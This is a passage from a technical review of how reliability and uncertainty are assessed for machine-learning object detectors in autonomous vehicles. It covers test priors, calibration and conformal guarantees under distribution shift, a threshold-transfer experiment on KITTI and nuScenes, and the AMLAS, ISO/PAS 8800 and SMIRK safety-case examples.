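| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. However, the result is then only as reliable as the reasons for that confidence, since an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test at all (last row of the table).

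In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million. They asked what the observer must have believed before the test. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given the system a 46% chance, so the test raised the estimate by only about four percentage points.

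A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be reliable. If a company's method has worked on all of its last ten projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success on the next is 11 in 12. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. Measuring it is at least as hard for a retrained network, whose weights may all have changed.

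*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses test data to estimate how often small changes to an input alter a classifier's answer. It combines this with the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use, to estimate the probability of misclassifying a random input. That estimate could serve as prior knowledge for an assessment of the whole system. It has a clearer basis than an expert's general impression, but it still depends on the operational profile, so if a team underestimated the amount of night driving, its prior would be wrong too.

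A pessimistic prior doesn't make up for poor records either. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They find that logs which record that the monitor failed, but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A carmaker should therefore record which kind of error occurred before it starts counting failures.

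### Four levels of uncertainty

Confidence in the assumptions behind a test is harder to quantify than the test result. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd sort the doubts with a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow:

- Level 1 is chance in the world, which engineers can describe with a variance. Two equally good sets of 299 drives will contain different pedestrians.
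- Level 2 is the strength of belief that the evidence supports, which engineers can express as a probability or a confidence interval. The zero-failure bound belongs here.
- Level 3 concerns whether the evidence behind that probability is complete and valid. The 299 drives may include nobody in a wheelchair.
- Level 4 is doubt about the structure of the problem itself. The team may not know which features of people or streets affect the detector, and so can't list what is missing.

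Ordinary probability works at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, an expert may offer a subjective probability or use related methods that represent incomplete evidence. At level 4, the team can't get reliable numbers and has to rely mostly on qualitative judgement. Burton and Herd also grade the severity of uncertainty at each level, from certainty through mild and severe to ignorance. They would have high confidence in a safety argument only if the uncertainty were no worse than mild at all four levels. A team with a narrow confidence interval would fail this test if it had no idea whether its drives were representative.

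Doubt can enter an argument through its context (the assumed conditions), its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Burton and Herd apply this division, which comes from earlier work on safety cases, to a pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar images. The context is in doubt because the team must know what the familiar range includes to define "unfamiliar". The evidence that the monitor works is weak because truly unfamiliar images are rare. The inference may fail because many missed pedestrians may appear in ordinary-looking images that the monitor would not flag.

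Doubts about the context, the evidence and the inference need different remedies. To reduce doubt about the context, Burton and Herd suggest restricting where the system operates, or simplifying its task to detecting all obstacles, human or not. Specially made test images would strengthen the evidence. For the inference, they propose experiments to measure how often unfamiliar images cause errors. More ordinary test drives would do little to reduce any of these doubts.

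Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible when engineers understand either the model or its environment and task well. They consider it inconceivable, with the methods available in 2023, when engineers understand neither. This judgement is also qualitative, and they don't measure how complex an environment can be before the argument fails. It still gives a carmaker a reason to start with a narrow operational design domain and widen it as evidence from the road accumulates.

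### Should a safety case have a score?

Some researchers want to express all these doubts as a single probability that the safety claim is true. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for a formal treatment because engineers can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) favour probability because it treats different sources of doubt in the same way. They count it as a benefit of the method if the calculation shows little ground for confidence before a system enters service.

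A simple calculation shows what this can add. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini suggested a conservative rule: assume that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the estimate is false. Suppose the tests support a miss rate of one in 1,000, and the team is 99% confident that its drives represent real traffic. The pessimistic rate is then

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.011$$

or about 11 misses per 1,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt about the drives, so recording ten times as many of the same kind would hardly lower it.

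The objection is that somebody has to supply the 99%. Burton and Herd note that numerical methods need reliable confidence values for the parts of an argument, and these values are uncertain and subjective. The result also depends on how the values are combined. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and the team is 95% confident in each, its confidence in all ten is 60% if the doubts are independent, but could be anywhere from 50% to 95% if they are not.

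*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a dispute over Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that can also assign probabilities to them. Critics found that proposed scoring techniques gave implausible results in some cases. The method's defenders reply that they score arguments conservatively, and only after judging them sound. In interviews with 19 practitioners, some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to single numbers.

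Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, attribute the limited use of numerical methods for assessing confidence to problems such as subjectivity, scalability and trustworthiness. Their alternative lets people describe confidence in deliberately vague terms such as "high", which the software represents as ranges without sharp boundaries. This avoids false precision, but two assessors may still mean different things by the same term.

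Other teams look for defeaters, which *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) defines as attacks on particular claims or evidence. A defeater might be "none of the night drives included snow". Teams can use a score to see that doubt about the test drives matters more than the number of drives, but the score is a weak pass mark because a second expert could reasonably replace 99% with 90%, which would raise the pessimistic miss rate from about 1% to 10%. A written defeater is easier to act on, because the team can record drives in snow or exclude snow from the conditions in which the car may use the system.

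## What experiments show about measured uncertainty

If the detector's output indicated when a detection was likely to be wrong, the braking software could ignore that detection or the car could slow down. Researchers have developed several ways to get such a signal, and most of them work well on data like those used to set them up. Experiments since 2019 have tested how well they work on other data.

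### Confidence scores and ensembles

The simplest signal is the confidence score that the detector already gives each box. Scores are calibrated if they match the results, so that about 90% of the boxes with scores near 0.9 are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the $N$ boxes into bins by score and, in each bin $B_m$, compare the share of correct boxes with the average score:

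$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{correct}(B_m) - \text{score}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes. In one bin, 600 boxes have an average score of 0.9, and 80% of them are correct. In the other, 400 boxes have an average score of 0.6, and 65% are correct. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the boxes gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

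A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a model that gives every output the same average probability is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE also includes only the boxes the detector draws, so a missed pedestrian doesn't affect it.

Engineers can correct scores without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw output by a single number before converting it into a score, and they choose that number using held-out images. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a score of 0.98 into 0.88. Platt scaling also adds a constant, and isotonic regression fits a stepped curve from old scores to new ones. With all three methods, engineers can rely on the corrected scores to match the results only for images like the held-out ones.

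These corrections also leave the order of the scores within a class largely unchanged, so a shadow that scored higher than a real pedestrian before usually won't score lower afterwards. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis on models that give no answer when their confidence is low, concludes that calibration alone can't fix such ranking errors.

Engineers can also train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. This can reveal epistemic uncertainty, because networks with few examples to learn from may give different answers. But they may also all give the same wrong answer. If the training images include hardly any wheelchairs, for example, every network may fail to detect a person using one.

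### Methods with a guarantee

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a model's output and guarantees how often the truth will lie within that margin. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the edges of a detector's boxes. In a simplified version, engineers set aside 99 boxes and measure how far the left edge of each is from its true position. If the 90th smallest error is 12 pixels, they add a margin of 12 pixels on each side of future left edges. The error on a new box is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it will be within the margin at least 90% of the time.

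This argument works for any network and any pattern of errors, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the new box and the 99 earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A night image doesn't satisfy this if the team collected all its calibration images by day.

The guarantee is also weaker for a whole box than for a single edge. A box has four edges, and a 10% risk for each could add up to 40%, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. At that setting, Ries and colleagues found that the simplest version covered 75% of boxes on KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. The guarantee holds only on average. If a fifth of the boxes come from night images, coverage could be 94% by day and 74% at night and still average 90%.

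Conformal risk control extends the method to other errors, including missed objects. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use it to choose how high a box's score must be before the car acts on it. They run the detector on $n$ calibration images and calculate $\hat{R}$, the average share of objects missed per image, at each possible threshold. They then take the highest threshold that satisfies

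$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the miss budget. The second term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image. With a 1% budget, the team therefore needs at least 99 images even if the detector misses nothing. The expected share of missed objects then stays within the budget, again only if the next image is exchangeable with the calibration images.

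An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that estimates how far to trust an existing one. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes how the approach separates three sources of uncertainty: how well the model fits, the quality of the current input, and whether the model is operating within its intended scope. In an example from *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), a wrapper for traffic sign recognition might check scope by comparing the car's GPS position with the area the developers intended. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, such as signs seen in heavy rain, and each group has its own error estimate. The wrapper combines that estimate with the probability that the model is out of scope and can report the result at a requested confidence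 level.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) lists wrappers and conformal prediction as methods that can offer statistical guarantees. But an error rate estimated for a group applies to new inputs only if they resemble the ones tested in that group. If nobody included dirt on the lens as a factor, the estimate won't change when the lens is dirty.

A team could take such factors from its hazard analysis. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for an object detector in automated valet parking in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They use hazard analysis and fault trees to identify critical conditions. They then combine these conditions with data and model uncertainty in one probability model, which they update from observations while the system runs.

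### When conditions change

In the best-known early test, Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers and then distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion increased, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted test images, but its calibration error rose sharply under heavy distortion. Ensembles generally did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

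Newer classifiers don't all behave this way. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones. The recent networks were underconfident on ordinary images, and their calibration error fell as distortion increased. Distortion tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled these networks' underconfidence. Their accuracy still fell, so the lower calibration error didn't mean they classified distorted images better.

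Recalibration can remove this accidental advantage. On ordinary images, temperature scaling cut the calibration error of one recent network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. For another, EVA, it raised the error at the two highest levels of distortion, by 0.018 and 0.034.

Tests on object detectors are closer to the carmaker's problem. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, on normal and artificially corrupted data. Without correction, its calibration error rose from 15.5% to 22.5% under corruption. With Platt scaling fitted separately for each type of object, it rose from 2.3% to 7.0%. Recalibration was still worthwhile, because the corrected error tripled but stayed below a third of the uncorrected one. On normal data, ensembles of six networks had slightly worse calibration than a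 single uncorrected network, partly because the step that merges their boxes confused small objects close together. The advantage that Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles therefore may not extend to every detector.

Calibration can also stay good while a detector becomes much less safe. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One of them, YOLO11m, had a calibration error of 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night. About three quarters of the boxes it drew around people were correct in both conditions, but it found 55% of the people on clear days and only 36% at night. A monitor that checked only whether confidence scores matched results would have reported a slight improvement. The day and night images came from different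 datasets, so darkness may not account for the whole drop.

The other two designs in that study became less well calibrated. Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. Whether calibration worsens under distribution shift depends on the model and the shift, so a team has to measure it in each condition and measure missed objects separately.

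Conformal guarantees can fail in the same circumstances. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the promised coverage held on ordinary test data but failed on data from a different source, and also when only the proportions of the diagnoses changed. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the standard method fell short of its promised coverage in some test environments with different mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Setting the margin for the worst case restored coverage in every environment, but the coverage was then far higher than necessary. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) also reduced the loss of coverage, but gave less specific answers.

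Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% on the share of objects a camera detector could miss. A threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Choosing new thresholds on night images brought misses back within the limit, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A car couldn't brake for all of those, so the new thresholds restored the guarantee but didn't make the detector usable at night.

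### The Patel and Jung experiment

In October 2026, Patel and Jung published a test of whether a limit on wrong detections that is met in one condition also holds in another. They trained an ensemble of four PointPillars LiDAR networks on each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The networks in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. Each network drew boxes around cars, and the ensemble kept a detection only if at least three of its four networks agreed on it.

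For each remaining detection, Patel and Jung calculated two uncertainty values. The spatial value measures how much the boxes disagree:

$$u_s = 1 - \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{k<l}\text{IoU}(b_k, b_l)$$

Here $m$ is the number of networks that drew a box, and IoU is the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If every pair has an IoU of 0.8, the spatial value is 0.2. The existence value is one minus the average confidence, counting a network that drew no box as zero. If three networks each give a confidence of 0.9 and the fourth draws no box, the existence value is 1 − 2.7/4, or 0.325.

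The system rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The performance target limits the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, calculated for each frame (one LiDAR scan) and averaged over frames. For example, if one frame has four accepted detections, one of them wrong, and another frame has no accepted detections, the shares are 25% and 0%, and the average is 12.5%. Patel and Jung fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before computing any outcome. They also set limits of 5% and 10%, but only for exploration, not as performance targets.

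The researchers chose each threshold with a method from *Learn then Test* (2021). Engineers list candidate thresholds in advance and test them in order, starting with the strictest. For each candidate, they calculate an upper bound on the probability of getting results at least this good if the true share of wrong detections were above the limit. If the bound is 5% or less, the candidate passes and they test the next. They stop at the first failure and use the last candidate that passed.

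Testing the thresholds in a fixed order limits the risk of selecting an inadequate one to 5%. If engineers tested 100 inadequate thresholds separately, up to five on average could pass by chance. With a fixed order, they can select an inadequate threshold only if the first inadequate one on the list passes.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this kind of control works for any model and any data distribution. But the selection data must be drawn independently, and the guarantee covers only later data from the same distribution. For a 1% limit, Learn then Test also needs at least 299 error-free units, compared with 99 for conformal risk control. It gives 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the limit, while conformal risk control limits only the average error over many possible calibration sets.

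Patel and Jung then used each threshold unchanged in a different condition. They moved thresholds between near and far distance, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, in both directions. From separate test data, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average share of wrong detections in the new condition. The possible outcomes were:

- *applicable*, if the whole interval was within the limit;
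- *not applicable*, if the whole interval was above it;
- *not determined*, if the limit fell inside the interval.

The 240 outcomes covered every combination of eight transfers, two uncertainty values, three limits and five random divisions of the data. When Patel and Jung counted each frame as an independent unit, 168 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". When they counted each recorded sequence as one unit, only five were, all of them "applicable" and all on nuScenes at the 10% limit.

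### Counting by frame or by sequence

A nuScenes sequence has about 40 annotated frames, half a second apart. If the ensemble mistakes a roadside skip for a car in most of them, those errors all concern the same skip, so counting each frame as an independent observation makes the confidence interval much too narrow.

Dividing frames at random can also put nearly identical frames in both the data used to select a threshold and the data used to test it. Patel and Jung checked the effect of this by keeping each sequence in one part while still counting individual frames. Every transfer that had been not applicable in at least four of the five divisions was not applicable again. Overlap between the two parts therefore doesn't explain those failures, but the number of independent observations behind them is still uncertain.

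The count by sequence is safer, though it may lose information by reducing each sequence to one average. With this count, the experiment does not show for any transferred threshold whether it meets the 1% limit. The results by frame are better treated as signs of what can go wrong than as proven failure rates.

### What went wrong after the transfers

Counted by frame, moving the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI was the only transfer that was not applicable at the 1% limit in all five divisions. At the same limit, one change of distance was not applicable in one division and another was not applicable in three, while no change of weather had this result in any division. At the 10% limit, transfers into far distance and into rain were not applicable in at least four divisions for at least one of the uncertainty values.

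Researchers often judge an uncertainty value by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how AUROC changed in four transfers with failures, and the share of wrong detections before the threshold removed any.

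| Transfer | Uncertainty value | AUROC | Share of all detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC indicated a problem only for distance. In rain it didn't fall, even though the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 0.09 to 0.17. These figures come from one split of the data, with a threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit.

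This can happen even if the threshold separates correct from wrong detections equally well in clear weather and in rain. Suppose it accepts 60% of correct detections and 15% of wrong ones in both. Of 1,000 detections in clear weather, 670 are correct and 330 wrong, so it accepts about 402 correct and 50 wrong, and 11% of the accepted detections are wrong. In rain, 580 are correct and 420 wrong, so it accepts 348 correct and 63 wrong, and the share rises to 15% because more of the detections were wrong to begin with. In the experiment, wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames, which raised the average further, since a wrong detection has more effect in a frame with few other accepted detections.

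The uncertainty scale differed between the datasets. The median spatial uncertainty of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes, even though AUROC was much higher on KITTI. Each dataset had its own ensemble, so this result doesn't show what would happen to one detector in a new city.

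The experiment covers one network architecture, one class of object (cars) and one way of estimating uncertainty (ensembles). The nuScenes networks had only about half their planned training, and the ensemble of four found 40% of the annotated cars after voting. The rain results come from 24 recorded scenes, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. A carmaker couldn't apply the percentages to its own detector, but it could repeat the test, and it has good reason not to rely on AUROC alone.

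### Fewer false detections, more missed cars

Rejecting uncertain detections reduces unwanted braking but can also discard detections of real cars before they reach the path-planning software. At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds with an applicable outcome kept at most 29% of correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the same condition kept little more, with medians of at most 33%. Most of the loss therefore came from the strict limit and the detector's quality, not from the transfer.

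The 29% also leaves out cars lost in the vote. If the 29% applied to all of nuScenes, only about 12% of the annotated cars would reach the planning software. In an extreme case, when the spatial threshold from KITTI was applied to nuScenes, it met the limit because almost no frame had an accepted detection. A frame with no accepted detections counts as 0% wrong, so a system that rejects every car would also meet the limit.

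Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, tested in the same conditions, for the minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planning software. Taylor and colleagues' night results show why a limit on misses isn't enough on its own either. Some detectors won't meet both targets at any threshold, and the team would then need a better detector or another sensor.

Where there is room to choose, the team can state the exchange openly. Taylor and colleagues define $\lambda$ as the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability $p$ of being real, keeping it has an expected cost of $1-p$ and dropping it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$. The system should keep the box when $\lambda p \ge 1-p$, or

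$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 9$, the rule keeps every box that has at least a 10% chance of being real. The rule depends on $p$ being right, so $p$ needs to be recalibrated wherever it is poorly calibrated. Choosing $\lambda$ is a safety decision. A detector's developers can't get the value from their test data, because it depends on the consequences of a needless stop and of a missed car on the road where the detector is used.

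### What to do after each outcome

Patel and Jung connect each result to an engineering measure. They add a fourth result for cases where even the strictest candidate threshold fails in the original condition, leaving none to transfer.

| Outcome | What the team has learned | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The transferred threshold meets the limit in the new condition | Use it there, provided enough real cars still get through to meet the second target |
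| Not applicable | The transferred threshold exceeds the limit | Choose a threshold for that condition or a common one for several; otherwise restrict where or how the function works, or add protection in tracking, sensor fusion or planning |
| Not determined | There are too few data, or the true share is close to the limit | Record more independent sequences and treat the condition as unverified |
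| No threshold selected | The detector can't show that it meets the limit even in the original condition | Record more data there, or ask for a different division of the vehicle's risk limit |

An applicable or not applicable outcome has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, if the units really are independent.

With separate thresholds for rain and clear weather, the car needs a signal to choose between them. A rain sensor can provide it but makes mistakes, which the team has to include in the error limit. A common threshold doesn't need this signal, but it must pass in every condition it covers. For near and far distance, common thresholds never gave a "not applicable" outcome, but they rejected more correct detections nearby than a threshold chosen for near distance alone.

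With public data, the usual result will be "not determined". Showing that a transferred threshold meets the 1% limit takes at least 368 independent sequences from the new condition, none with a wrong accepted detection, but the nuScenes validation set has only 24 daytime sequences in rain. A carmaker can record more, but until it does, it can't cite a result from dry roads as evidence that the detector meets the same limit in rain.

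## What happened when teams followed a structured process

A team that knows how many night drives to record still has to decide where its error limit comes from, who runs the test and what happens if the detector fails. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, sets the order of these decisions and ends with a safety case for one ML component. York first published it as guidance in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version.

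### The six stages of AMLAS

At each stage, the team takes documents and data from earlier work, adds its own, and writes one part of the safety argument. AMLAS supplies a pattern for each part, a diagram of claims and evidence with blanks. The first pattern opens with the claim that a named component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. A carmaker would write "pedestrian detector" as the component's name.

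| Stage | What the team starts with | What it produces | What it argues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, the system and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its requirements in the stated environment, assuming the hazard analysis got them right |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements and the same descriptions | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness, with a check of them by experts or in simulation | The measurable requirements capture what the component's requirements intended |
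| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and reasons for them; separate development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team made the data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | The measurable requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | The model passes on the internal test data, and the team chose and trained it sensibly |
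| 5. Verification | The model, the measurable requirements and the verification data | Independent test results, and sometimes mathematical proofs | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the system and environment descriptions, and the specification of the computer it will run on | A log of assumptions, a check of the computer and its software, integration tests | The installed component still meets its safety requirements, and the team will deal with any assumption that fails in use |

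The whole process relies on the hazard analysis done before stage 1. If that analysis overlooked people in wheelchairs, the omission can pass through all six stages, so the first pattern states this reliance as an explicit assumption.

In stage 5, the testers must be independent of the developers and should look for difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Verification data therefore contain a higher proportion of difficult images than ordinary traffic does, so the error rate on them isn't an estimate of the error rate on the road.

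After a failed test, the team returns to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images of rain. It should also collect new verification data, because the old failures have influenced the new model. AMLAS does not specify a maximum number of repeats, a minimum number of test images or an acceptable risk of passing a bad model. Paterson and colleagues' open questions include how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, how to justify the data from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid.

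### One requirement, from hazard to test

In January 2025, BSI published a worked use of ISO/PAS 8800 for a detector of traffic signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows several requirements through a single pass of development, leaving out deployment. Hawkins also helped to write AMLAS, and both documents use the same example, so the agreement between them isn't independent evidence. The requirement to find stop signs develops as follows:

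1. The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign, fails to stop and collides with something.
2. Safety analysis of the vehicle gives a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
3. The detector must correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
4. The model must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, at every listed level of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.
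5. The data must include every viable combination of those levels.
6. Testers add more and more artificial haze to the verification images. The selected model keeps its mean average precision above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

An assessor could trace the wording from the last step back to the first, but the numbers are harder to trace because Hawkins doesn't give the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles or the calculation that turns it into 95%. The document does list what the calculation depends on: how many stop signs the car encounters, how many frames it captures of each, and how many detections the decision software needs before it acts.

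The 95% is also ambiguous, because a team could apply it to each sign separately or to the pooled frames of all signs. If the team pools the frames, a detector could miss one sign in 20 completely and still pass, which is the same weakness as counting misses per image instead of per pedestrian.

Mean average precision causes a further problem. It combines, over all score thresholds, the share of the detector's boxes that are right and the share of signs it finds. By the usual calculation, a detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false boxes, and never finds the rest, scores 0.90. That score meets the requirement set for the model, but the detector still fails its own requirement. Hawkins writes that the team must justify the threshold against the detector's requirements, but describes this only for a separate requirement that signs be within 1.2 metres of their true position. The proposed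 check is that boxes too poor for the precision limit also break the distance limit. The check needed for safety is the converse, that boxes more than 1.2 metres out count against the detector.

Taken literally, the data requirement is very demanding. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some can't occur. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of roughly 1,200 per kind, which is fewer than the number of combinations. Hawkins found too little heavy rain in the data and added synthetic images. The requirement also covers fog from "none" to "high", but Hawkins doesn't convert the final test's haze level of 0.5 into a visibility distance, so a reader can't tell whether the test reached "high".

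Two teams that followed this example would probably produce the same set of documents. They could easily disagree about whether the same detector passed.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe following AMLAS from start to finish in a two-year Swedish project between research institutes and companies. They built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, in a commercial driving simulator and published the code, the data and the whole safety case. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than the York researchers who wrote it, although those researchers gave them a workshop.

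SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network called YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs that part, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data. A few written rules then reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian, before the car brakes. If the autoencoder rejects an object, the rejection is permanent and SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver.

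The operational design domain was deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes.

The team identified two dangers in their hazard analysis: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. They then set numerical requirements to address these, taking most of them from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. The central requirement, that the detector should identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that the figure worked in their simulator, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable rate of harm.

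For data, the simulator offered eight human figures. The team used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Each figure walked or ran through 616 scripted scenarios. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then ran the verification, with these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
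|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the detector exceeded its limit on false positives. Its developers had chosen a score threshold that gave 0.1% false positives on development data, where the only objects besides people were cylinders. The verification data also included cubes and pyramids, and the detector mistook some of the pyramids for people. The autoencoder rejected all of these shapes, but it also rejected many pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

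One figure, the construction worker, accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses. With the check in place, the system missed him about 30 times as often as the businesswoman. His work clothes may have been the reason, since the training data included no construction workers. The overall miss rate stayed below 7%, so the system still met the requirement. The safety case's log of known errors covers children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the construction worker, although road workers spend their days close to traffic.

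Whether the check made SMIRK safer depends on how the harm from missed pedestrians compares with the harm from false positives. Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false positives and added nine times as many misses. About half of the original false positives were boxes that fitted badly around real children, for whom braking would have been right. But according to the hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses and can do almost nothing about sudden braking for no reason. Pedestrians also appeared in 97% of the test images, so the balance would be more favourable to the check on a road where the radar mostly detects other things. The team's limits of 7% for misses and 0.1% for false positives imply some trade-off between the two, but the paper doesn't derive it from the harm each would do.

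In the last row of the table, the test limit does not match the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, so at most 1% can have two or more. The test reports use a limit of 3%. With the check switched on, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so the system passed the test but failed the requirement as written, although the paper concludes that SMIRK met all its requirements.

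The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it was. Verification used about 200,000 images of pedestrians, but they came from 1,848 scenarios with only three pedestrian figures. The detector's ability to recognise people it has never seen before was therefore tested on a sample of three, and the system had trouble with one of them.

Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance to cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hardly slowed before impact. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. Even if the scenarios had been random draws from real driving, braking in all 25 would rule out only a braking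 failure rate above about 11%.

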